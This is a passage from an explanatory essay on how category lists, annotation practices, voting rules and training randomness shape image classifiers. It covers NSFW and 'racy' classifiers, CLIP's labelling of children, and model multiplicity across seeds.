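A classifier with a fixed list treats a deleted category in a predictable way. Take the picture from the first section, with scores of 0.66 for explicit, 0.24 for suggestive and 0.10 for neither. If the developer deletes category *k* and changes nothing else, softmax gives each remaining category *i* the score

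$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_k}$$

Deleting "explicit" raises the score for "suggestive" from 0.24 to 0.24/0.34, or about 0.71. This is higher than the original score for "explicit", and nothing in the output shows that the picture's top category was removed. Retraining on the shorter list would change the scores, but the classifier would still have to assign the picture to one of the remaining categories.

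A residual category such as "other" helps only if the system responds sensibly to the objects assigned to it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The software had a category for pedestrians, but its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never put her in that category.

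The software used an object's category to predict where the object would go. It predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. Whenever it changed an object's category, it also stopped using its record of the object's earlier movement, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking into the car's path.

Most of the data came from laser and radar sensors rather than a camera, and the categories were only part of the cause of the crash. The Board primarily blamed the car's operator, who was looking at a phone, and also faulted Uber's management of safety. Still, although the list of categories looked complete, the designers' assumptions about the members of each category left a gap.

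### Adding the category "child"

With some models, anyone can rewrite the list without retraining. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions to turn both into lists of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar numbers. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each category, and the model picks the text most similar to the picture. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write this as

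$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \ \mathrm{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the list of categories, $t_c$ is the text for category *c*, $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the parts of the model that turn pictures and texts into numbers, and sim measures similarity. The model always picks a category from the list, even when all of them fit the picture badly.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The list of 21 categories included 14 from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, added "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". No face belongs in any of these seven added categories, so every answer that uses one is a mistake.

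People under 20 got these answers most often. The researchers then added one more category, "child", and ran the pictures through again.

| Age | Crime-related or non-human, original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
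| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The original list had categories for men and women but none for children, and CLIP often labeled toddlers "thief" or "animal". Adding "child" to the list moved children under ten from the group most often given such labels to the group least often given them.

This result is the clearest support for the prediction that changing the scheme changes who bears the errors. But part of it was inevitable. CLIP picks the most similar text, so a new category can only take pictures away from the old ones, and no group's figure could have risen. The experiment did show how unevenly the figures would fall, by more than 85% for children under ten and hardly at all for adults. It does not show that protecting one group shifts the errors onto another.

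The kind of mistake also varied by race, at least on the original list. CLIP put 14.4% of the pictures of Black people in a non-human category, compared with under 8% for every other group. It put pictures of White people (24.9%) and Indian people (24.4%) in the crime-related categories most often. Removing only the animal words would therefore help a different group than removing only the crime words. Agarwal and colleagues did not report how adding "child" changed the figures by race, and they describe the whole test as exploratory. They also chose the bad categories to provoke bad answers, so the percentages don't measure how often a deployed system insults people.

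Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models of this type to see whether larger ones handle awkward cases better, though they did not repeat the "child" test. One task was to sort cars into "urban" and "country" types, and the researchers had to put those categories into words. They described urban cars as compact, sports or sedan, and country cars as truck, jeep or pickup. The pictures were composites, so a pickup might appear on a city street next to a traffic light. For each model, they recorded accuracy on the combination of car, background and nearby object that it handled worst.

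Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. For the worst combination of cars and surroundings, the correlation was only 0.05. Three models that were all between 83% and 85% accurate on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on that combination. A developer therefore cannot rely on a bigger model to classify the misfits correctly. The researchers kept the list of categories fixed, so these results do not show how the models would have done with a different list.

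The name of a category can also carry associations that nobody wrote into the list. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines a large collection of captioned web pictures that developers have used to train versions of CLIP. It reports that men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, were linked with crime-related content more strongly than expected. Someone who adds "criminal" to the category list of a model trained on this collection may also bring in that association.

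### Who writes the lists inside companies

Lexicographers made ImageNet's list, but a company selling a product has to choose its own. Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, interviewed people who build computer vision products in industry. They found that these workers defined identity categories partly from their own position in the world, and that gaps in their experience could lead to results they had not foreseen. Such interviews show where a judgement may come from, but not how the finished product affects people.

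Facebook's choice of categories for describing photographs is unusually well documented. Since 2016, Facebook has generated short descriptions of photographs for blind users, whose screen readers read them aloud. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs how it chose the categories. Thirty people looked through a sample of photographs and noted the most prominent things in each. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts, then removed 103 of them because they were disputed, hard to define visually or hard for an algorithm to learn. The removed concepts included "young", "happy", "landmark" and every word for gender.

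Facebook said it omitted gender because gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show. This is a position on how to treat people. Earlier research had found that blind users of social networks wanted to know the gender, race and appearance of the people in pictures. Facebook knew that its own users wanted more detail, but decided that the risk of a wrong or offensive description mattered more.

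Other organisations chose different categories. In 2020 Google replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image service, reasoning that appearance does not reveal gender. Amazon's service still labelled faces as male or female in April 2021. The Cooper Hewitt museum in New York, whose staff write descriptions by hand, holds that blind visitors should get whatever information sighted visitors can see. Its descriptions therefore include skin tone, and also gender where this is "clearly performed and/or verifiable".

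Leaving a category out does not stop people from applying it. Facebook no longer infers gender, but it kept the labels "beard" and "jewelry", and a listener who hears "one person, beard" will probably conclude that the person is a man. This may still be an improvement, because the listener knows that the conclusion is a guess.

The evidence is mixed on the prediction that choices lose their traces, because a record of a decision may exist but may not show an outsider what the system does now. Facebook's researchers published their counts and reasons, as Yang and colleagues did for ImageNet. But Facebook did not publish its current policy, and Hanley and colleagues had to piece it together from a review of 539 search results, many of them duplicates. When Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 concepts in January 2021, it did not say whether the rules about gender and race still applied.

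### Written policies as definitions

Operators now use general models for moderation, and with these models the list and its definitions can be one document. The document can include what a bare list cannot, such as an exception for medical photographs or an instruction to send unclear cases to a person. In principle this deals with the problem of the closed list, because the document can give the model an alternative to putting a picture in the nearest category.

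It also makes the choice of categories more visible. The five policies that Piao and colleagues compared gave very different results for the same pictures, and anyone could read the policies to find out why. A company that kept its old versions would have a dated record of every change, which is close to what Bowker and Star recommend. In practice, the choice can still be hard to see, as with Bluesky's "porn" label, whose meaning Majumdar and colleagues had to piece together.

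A written policy can only contain the distinctions that somebody thought of. The list in the CLIP experiment was also text, and adding "child" to it was easy, but the researchers did so only after they had broken the results down by age and seen a problem. An operator who never breaks results down this way has no reason to edit the policy, even if editing it is easy.

### A list of birds

The cases so far are nearly all about people, so they don't show that every change to a label set is a moral one. NABirds, which Van Horn and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a collection of about 48,000 photographs of North American birds. It covers 400 species but has 555 categories, because the males, females and young of one species can look quite different. The list therefore follows appearance in some places and biology in others, which breaks Bowker and Star's rule about consistent principles, as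 the ICD does. But mixing the two has a practical reason and doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

Species categories also change. North American ornithologists revise their official checklist every year, splitting some species and merging others based on new evidence about genes, songs and where populations interbreed. In 2016 they split the western scrub-jay into two species, the California scrub-jay and Woodhouse's scrub-jay. A classifier trained on the older list will keep returning "western scrub-jay" with the same confidence as before, although that label is always wrong under the current list.

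So a label set can be contingent and out of date without containing much moral judgement. Values may still enter through how the labels are used. If a conservation agency counts birds with the classifier, a split can turn one common species into a common one and a rare one, and the agency may owe the rare one protection. But the ornithologists' reasons for the split were about birds, and a critic would probably find no hidden commitment in them.

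Updating the list can also require someone to look at the photographs again. Every photograph labeled "western scrub-jay" now belongs to one of two species, and the old label does not record which.

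## Labelling the training images

Once a list of categories exists, someone has to apply it to every training picture. For a category such as "sexually explicit", developers pay people to look at thousands of pictures, then combine their answers into one label for each picture.

### From a definition to a label

Labelling usually starts with instructions and examples. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe how a small firm in Sofia labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. The client sent a document with step-by-step instructions and example pictures, which the firm's founder explained to five annotators (people who label data). The annotators tried the task in the office while a colleague walked around answering questions, then worked from home and sent him further questions by chat.

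Annotators have to use judgment even when their instructions are definite. Hive's rule about visible female nipples, taken alone, requires them to decide whether the chest in the picture is a woman's.

Developers often collect several answers per picture and combine them by majority vote or averaging. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, say that safety evaluations often have only three to five answers per item. They collected far more for their own dataset, DIVE, to see how different people judge the same AI-generated pictures.

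Developers also check the raters, and these checks can remove people who disagree. Each DIVE rater saw about 50 pictures plus five harmless ones, such as a photo of an Irish dog, that they were supposed to mark "not at all harmful". Someone who chose that answer every time without looking would pass the test, so the researchers also flagged anyone who gave it more than 35 times. This rule would also flag someone who honestly found most of the pictures harmless. A reviewer then looked at the flagged person's comments and timing before deciding whether to discard their answers. The full dataset has 35,164 ratings, and the main analysis used 31,980.

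### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain picture explicit. A developer asks *n* of them, chosen at random, where *n* is odd, and labels the picture "explicit" if more than half say so. The chance of that label is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

with *p* = 0.4. For five raters, this adds up the chances that exactly three, four or five of them say "explicit", which are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010. The total is about 32%.

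| Raters | Chance that the label is "explicit" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 21 | 17% |
| 51 | 7% |

The picture and public opinion are the same in every row, so the label depends partly on the size of the panel. That size often depends on cost. At a firm in Buenos Aires that Miceli and colleagues also visited, an analyst said that one client would not pay for a second person to check the labels.

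The voting rule can matter more than the number of raters. If one "explicit" vote out of five is enough, the chance of that label rises to 92%, and if all five raters have to agree, it falls to 1%. The first rule suits a developer who mainly fears missing explicit pictures, and the second suits one who mainly fears hiding harmless ones. Choosing any voting rule involves a value judgement, and this includes majority voting, even if nobody discusses it.

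After a majority vote, a picture that split the panel three to two has the same label as one on which all five agreed. Developers could keep this difference by training on the proportions of the answers. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that this takes a one-line change to the code. The target for the split picture would then be 0.4, and the operator would have to decide how to treat such pictures when setting the threshold. Majority voting became the default because annotation platforms produced a single label per item and most developers kept that convention.

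The table's figures also hold only if the raters are a random sample of the public. Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and 55% of one and 25% of the other would call the picture explicit. The overall share is still 40%, but five raters from the first group would label it explicit 59% of the time, and five from the second group 10% of the time. With 51 raters, the figures are about 76% and almost zero. A bigger panel makes the label more repeatable but does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of raters.

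### Who decides inside an annotation firm

Annotators at a firm may not be giving their own opinions. In 2019, Miceli and colleagues did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews at these firms, at larger annotation firms and at a computer vision company in Berlin. The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm worked with about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

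In Buenos Aires, an annotator who could not decide on a label asked a reviewer. The reviewer could ask a team leader, who could ask the quality department, which could ask the client. One reviewer, Elisabeth, remembered being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Most of the people the researchers asked at both firms said "quality" meant doing what the client expected.

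One job in Sofia was to label faces in personal photographs for a facial recognition model. The client asked by email for each person's sex, one of seven ethnicities and an age band. The bands were 0–2, 2–16, 16–65 and over 65, so a child of exactly two fitted two of them. Ali, who managed the job, called it easy and said that nobody had asked him any questions about it. To show how he identified someone over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes. The client had set a rule about years, and Ali applied it by looking for signs of a typical old face. Bowker and Star's account predicts this mixture of rules and prototypes.

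Miceli and colleagues argue that the labels mainly reflect the client's interpretation, which annotators come to see as obvious. Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' own views. Hiring a more varied group of annotators does little to correct the bias if the firm trains them all to give the client's answer.

The evidence is strongest for companies with clear hierarchies. The researchers chose such companies because they expected to be able to trace decisions there, and the finding may not apply to online marketplaces. Some annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, so their short answers may make them seem less critical than they were. Still, the fieldwork supports the prediction that choices become hard to trace, since the firms did not record who had settled a doubtful label or why.

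Published instructions do not fill this gap. When annotators' labels diverged, the Sofia firm brought them in for what its founder called "alignment meetings". Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork in computer vision laboratories, found something similar in the making of a research dataset. The dataset's standards and protocols depended on less visible "alignment work" that kept people cooperating, which a reader could not learn about from the protocol alone.

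### How much groups of raters differ

Measuring how a panel's makeup affects its judgements requires many raters of known background to judge the same pictures. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people in the United States and Britain from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. The 637 raters who remained after the quality checks judged 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each shown with the text prompt that produced it.

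For each picture, the raters said how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. An earlier paper on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
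| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The wording of the question affected the answers about as much as the choice of raters did. When the question was about other people, everyone gave higher scores, and the gap between women and men shrank from 0.23 to 0.09.

These differences are real but modest. On the first question, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The last difference is statistically detectable but too small to matter.

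Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to find out how often such differences would change a label. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and looked for pictures that one panel would usually call unsafe and the other safe. In each of the three kinds of harm, including the 300 sexually explicit pictures, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that panels of men passed. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures about bias that the other raters passed. The choice of panel therefore changed the label on roughly one picture in twenty.

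That figure does not apply to ordinary pictures, because the researchers drew theirs from a collection that five raters trained in safety policy had already judged, and preferred those on which the raters disagreed. The trained raters did not flag many pictures with stereotypes that the wider panel found harmful, but flagged some violent ones that the panel did not find harmful. This fits Miceli and colleagues' argument that instructions shape labels. But nobody recorded the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so these traits may partly explain the difference.

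### Is the disagreement just noise?

A developer may reply that disagreement among raters is noise, which majority voting is meant to remove. People hurry and click the wrong button, pictures are blurred and instructions are unclear. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority vote of 51 raters is right about 93% of the time.

A majority vote removes the labels of a 40% minority whether those people were careless or had a considered view. Stable labels are therefore no evidence that the outvoted people made mistakes.

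One way to test whether disagreement between groups of raters is noise is to check whether it repeats. Sirotkina used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults, made on a seven-point scale of attitudes. Sirotkina split each group at random into two halves and, in each half, calculated the gap between two groups' average scores for each image. If the gaps were pure chance, the correlation between the two sets would be close to zero. It was 0.74 for political party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender.

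Disagreement between Democrats and Republicans was therefore highly systematic, while most of the measured gap between men and women on any one image was noise. The low figures may be partly due to small samples, since each age group often had only seven to ten raters per image.

A classifier could also predict from the image alone whether liberals and conservatives would diverge, with 79% accuracy on whichever of the two outcomes was harder to predict. For demographic groups, the same method scored between 50% and 58%, little better than guessing. A second version that also learned from individual ratings reached 69% for age and 62% for gender.

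The images were about subjects such as immigration, guns and abortion, and people rated their attitudes. The results do not show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about which pictures are explicit.

The DIVE data are closer to that question, and they show a weaker pattern. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Women agreed with each other just 1.04 times as much as they agreed with men. The ratio was higher for Black raters aged 18 to 27 (1.39) and 28 to 43 (1.30), and both figures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Some of it may reflect values or experiences that nobody measured, and some is probably noise.

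The reply therefore holds for part of the disagreement but not as a general rule. A pattern in the disagreement also does not prove that both sides are equally right, because a rater who does not recognise a stereotype may be missing something that is in the picture. If no one on the panel recognises it, the label will be wrong however many raters vote.

### The "racy" scores

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested commercial classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or having medical tests. Microsoft's classifier scored two women in underwear 96% for "racy", meaning sexually suggestive, and two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to examine a breast as "explicitly sexual in nature", with 82% confidence.

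One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. His bare-chested picture scored below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% with the bra held up beside him. No sensible written definition would count a picture of a man as sexually suggestive because a bra was next to him, so the classifier was probably relying on what typical racy pictures contain.

Microsoft replied that its first results did not suggest that women got a disproportionate number of false alarms. Google said that it was continuing to improve its classifiers, and Amazon said that its service only returned labels for human moderators to evaluate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, guessed that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures. If Miceli and colleagues are right, the clients' instructions could have had the same effect whoever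 did the labelling.

Later tests show that the problem extended beyond three companies, but also that it varies. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three explicit-image classifiers that developers had used to filter datasets or generated images. They used two collections of everyday photographs that they assumed contained no explicit content, with 7,648 pictures of women and 15,086 of men. All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, by up to 17.9 percentage points. Many of the men the classifiers flagged looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms.

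One of the three classifiers had no training labels for explicit pictures. It used CLIP to compare each picture with 17 written concepts, and flagged any picture that came close enough to one of them. Like the others, it flagged women more often, so annotators' votes cannot fully explain the difference. But CLIP learned from captions, which may carry similar associations.

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three other classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes. Two flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% against 5.5%, and 7.7% against 4.5%). The third flagged about 35% of each. They also tested the classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored. All three flagged five of these, none flagged 55, and they disagreed on the other 83. Riccio and colleagues counted every flagged artwork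 as a mistake, but a platform with stricter rules would not.

For NudeNet, one of these classifiers, the developers used an existing Yahoo classifier to label the first 160,000 training pictures. Yahoo's judgements about what is explicit thus became part of NudeNet's training labels without anyone having to look at the pictures again.

In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) tested newer vision-language models on one of the collections that Leu and colleagues had used. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed pictures of women more often. Google's service still returned a "racy" score in Human Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision evaluation 2025 vs 2026*. None of these later tests reran the Guardian's photographs on the three commercial services, so they do not show whether the companies have closed the gap.

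The category "violent" seems to have a similar problem with typical examples. The study *What counts as harm* tested commercial moderation tools on 100 preview images from pornography. The tools flagged guns as violent but missed strangulation. Most definitions of violence would cover both, but a gun is probably the more typical example.

### Labels copied from records

Developers can take some labels from records instead of having people vote on them. They can use dates of birth for an age estimator and biopsy results for a skin cancer classifier. In a biopsy, a pathologist examines a sample of tissue.

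The prediction that rules and prototypes mix largely fails for labels of this kind. A 40-year-old who looks 25 gets the label "40" because the label is calculated from dates. The model may still learn to judge age by typical faces, since it has only the photograph. But then the mixing begins in training, and the mistake can be found by comparing the model's estimate with the label. The label "explicit" can't be checked against an independent fact in this way.

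Whether a label comes from a record or a judgement depends on the project as well as the category. In Sofia, Ali judged age by looking for wrinkles. Leu and colleagues also had to use perceived gender and age, because their web photographs came without records.

A label based on a biopsy depends partly on human judgement, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue, and pathologists sometimes disagree. But the tissue contains evidence that the photograph does not, so the result can show that a doctor's first impression was wrong. Judgement also affects which photographs get a label, because doctors usually take a biopsy only if something looks suspicious. A training set of only such cases will contain few cancers that looked harmless.

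Records can also preserve somebody's earlier judgement. If a developer had copied racial categories from apartheid-era South African identity cards, every annotator could have agreed on every label, but the labels would still have rested on officials' impressions of people's skin and hair. A critic has to ask how the officials filled in the record to find out whether such a label embeds a value judgement.

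## What training adds to the boundary

Each label in the training collection records somebody's decision about a picture. A deployed classifier mostly receives pictures that nobody has labelled, and how it classifies them depends on where training placed the boundary between the labelled ones. If chance determined parts of that boundary, those parts may not express anybody's values. This is the most serious objection to applying Bowker and Star's account to image classifiers.

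### Why the labels leave the boundary open

Suppose a filter uses only one number, the share of a picture that shows bare skin. Every training picture labelled "explicit" has a share above 70%, and every other training picture is below 40%. Cut-offs at 41% and 69% both fit all the labels, so the labels do not determine how to classify a new picture at 55%.

A typical input to a real image classifier has 150,528 numbers, which allow more than 10^362,000 different pictures. A network with millions of weights can fit the same labelled pictures in a great many ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this kind of problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

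Training still has to end with one particular function. Besides the labelled pictures, at least four things help to select it:

- **Architecture**, the arrangement of the network's units. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.
- **Starting weights**, which are random numbers.
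- **Data order**, because the program adjusts the weights after each small batch of pictures, and it shuffles the batches.
- **Dropout**, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them.

The developer chooses the architecture. A random number generator settles the other three, working from a number called the seed.

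Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's starting weights in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), and the trained networks disagreed as much as networks with completely different random settings. A later replication found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

### Training the same network twice

We can't see a surface in thousands of dimensions, but we can look at slices of it. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took three pictures at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Three pictures define a flat plane, and the points on it are blends of the three. The researchers recorded each network's answer at 2,500 points on each of 500 such planes, then counted how often two training runs gave the same answer.

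| Architecture | Points where two runs agreed | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Small vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Most points on these planes are blends of images that nobody would upload, so two ResNet-18 networks would agree on far more than 84% of real photographs. The transformer was a cut-down version, much less accurate than current transformers.

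Architecture visibly and consistently affected the boundaries. On a plane through pictures of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer had a region for "automobile" in every run, and the convolutional networks did not. Architecture also affected how the networks classified pictures that fit no category. One convolutional network classified pictures of random pixels as birds, while the transformer classified them as frogs or automobiles. Bowker and Star's account predicts that things that fit no category will be put in one anyway, but here the choice of category seems to be a by-product of the architecture.

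Somepalli and colleagues also gave 20% of the training pictures a random wrong label. Networks only just large enough to fit these labels split the planes into many small regions, which changed from run to run. Networks of the standard size had smooth boundaries again, but each mislabelled picture the researchers examined was in the middle of a region where the network gave the wrong answer. A label can therefore affect the answers for similar pictures, whether the labeller chose it carefully or by mistake.

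In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) measured the effect of the seed on real photographs. He did the experiments at Hive AI, the company that sells the classifier Bluesky uses. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Yet the network classified one test picture correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. For the first picture, the chance that exactly one of two random runs gets it right is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%.

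A developer cannot solve this by keeping the most accurate run. When Jordan split the test pictures into halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Their higher scores had mostly been luck with the particular pictures in the test.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Model multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. Even two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of pictures. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong on 10%, so they disagree on 20% if they never make a mistake on the same picture.

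With only two categories, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the share of pictures on which the models disagree is

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and *b* is the share of pictures that both get wrong.

| Pictures both models get wrong | Pictures on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 0% | 20% |

Repeated runs of one training procedure tend to be close to the middle row. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that models from two runs disagree about as often as either is wrong, provided their combined scores are well calibrated (labels scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time). At 90% accuracy with two categories, this means each model shares about half of its mistakes with the other.

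Lockfisch and colleagues tested this on medical images. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave them a new last layer with random starting weights, and trained them on five kinds of scan or microscope image. They did this 50 times for each combination of network and image type. Statistical tests found almost no differences in accuracy within each group of 50, but the diagnosis depended on the run for 1.2% of blood cell images with one architecture and for 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

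A larger network gave more stable diagnoses across runs when it was also more accurate. On retinal scans, for example, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans that got the same diagnosis in every run rose by about 10 percentage points. When the larger network was no more accurate, stability barely changed. Some pictures got the same wrong diagnosis in all 50 runs, and the last layer's random starting weights cannot explain those mistakes.

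Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) report a similarly high figure in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 small convolutional networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a few percentage points of the best. At least two of the remaining networks disagreed on up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. This measure counts a picture even if only one network differs from the other 99, so two networks picked at random would disagree much less often. On simple pictures of clothing, the figure was usually below 20%. When the researchers varied the starting weights, data order and dropout separately, starting weights mattered most for data in tables, but the three had fairly similar effects for pictures.

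Models can also agree with each other where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight networks from three families with human raters.

| | CIFAR-10 test pictures | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| All eight networks agreed | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| All human raters agreed | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Networks agreed, people did not | 50.4% | 33.5% |
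| People agreed, networks did not | 2.6% | 5.2% |

The comparison makes people look more divided than they were. About 51 people rated each CIFAR-10 picture, so a single careless click could break unanimity, and most of the disagreement was slight. The faces are better evidence because each had at most ten raters. The researchers trained the networks on one label per picture, which for the faces was the majority label, so the training labels did not record where people had differed.

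The last two rows of the table affect the argument in opposite ways. Where people agreed but the networks split, the cause is more likely to be differences between the networks than a clash of values. When eight networks gave the same answer to a question that divided people, their agreement is unlikely to be chance and is better explained by the practice of training on single labels.

### Cues that people would not use

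Two networks can also assign an image to the same category while relying on partly different pixels. Apicella and colleagues estimated which pixels most affected each network's output and found that these pixels overlapped only partly, even when the networks assigned the same category.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People usually named the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ResNet-50, a standard network, typically picks the texture in 70–80% of such cases.

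Later work has weakened this finding. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The textures were also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for the shapes in these pictures but only 0.29 for the textures.

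Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. Twenty people viewed pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories, and networks classified the same pictures. To disrupt local shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges.

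| | Accuracy kept with squares shuffled |
|---|---|
| People | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | 65% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced instead, so it depended much more on small shapes than on texture. A better training recipe more than doubled the same architecture's score on the shuffled pictures. The recipe therefore changed which cues the network depended on, though the developers who improved it may have been thinking only of accuracy.

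Backgrounds can also mislead networks, as Sarridis and colleagues found in tests with cars in unusual surroundings. An operator could not have told from ImageNet scores alone which models would perform well in these tests.

Some cues of this kind reflect human habits. The bra probably raised the "racy" score of a man's photograph because of who appears in such pictures and how people label them. Other cues may help a network classify images without meaning anything to people. We cannot tell whether a cue reflects human habits just from the fact that people would not use it.

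### Small changes that flip the answer

Researchers can often change a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. A program chooses the alteration by calculating, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the network's current answer less likely.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the lead of "explicit" over "suggestive" is a weighted sum of all 150,528 numbers, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each number by 0.01 in the harmful direction reduces the lead by

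$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$$

The picture in the first section had raw scores of 2.0 and 1.0, a lead of only 1.0, so the classifier's answer would flip. If the same small changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by about 0.004. Close to a given picture, real networks often behave enough like a simple sum for the method to work.

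How well a network resists such changes can depend heavily on the seed. For some networks, a program can prove that no change below a certain size will flip the answer for a given input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that scores for this proven resistance differed by up to 83 percentage points across ten seeds. For comparison, it cites an earlier study in which ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.5 points across 50 seeds.

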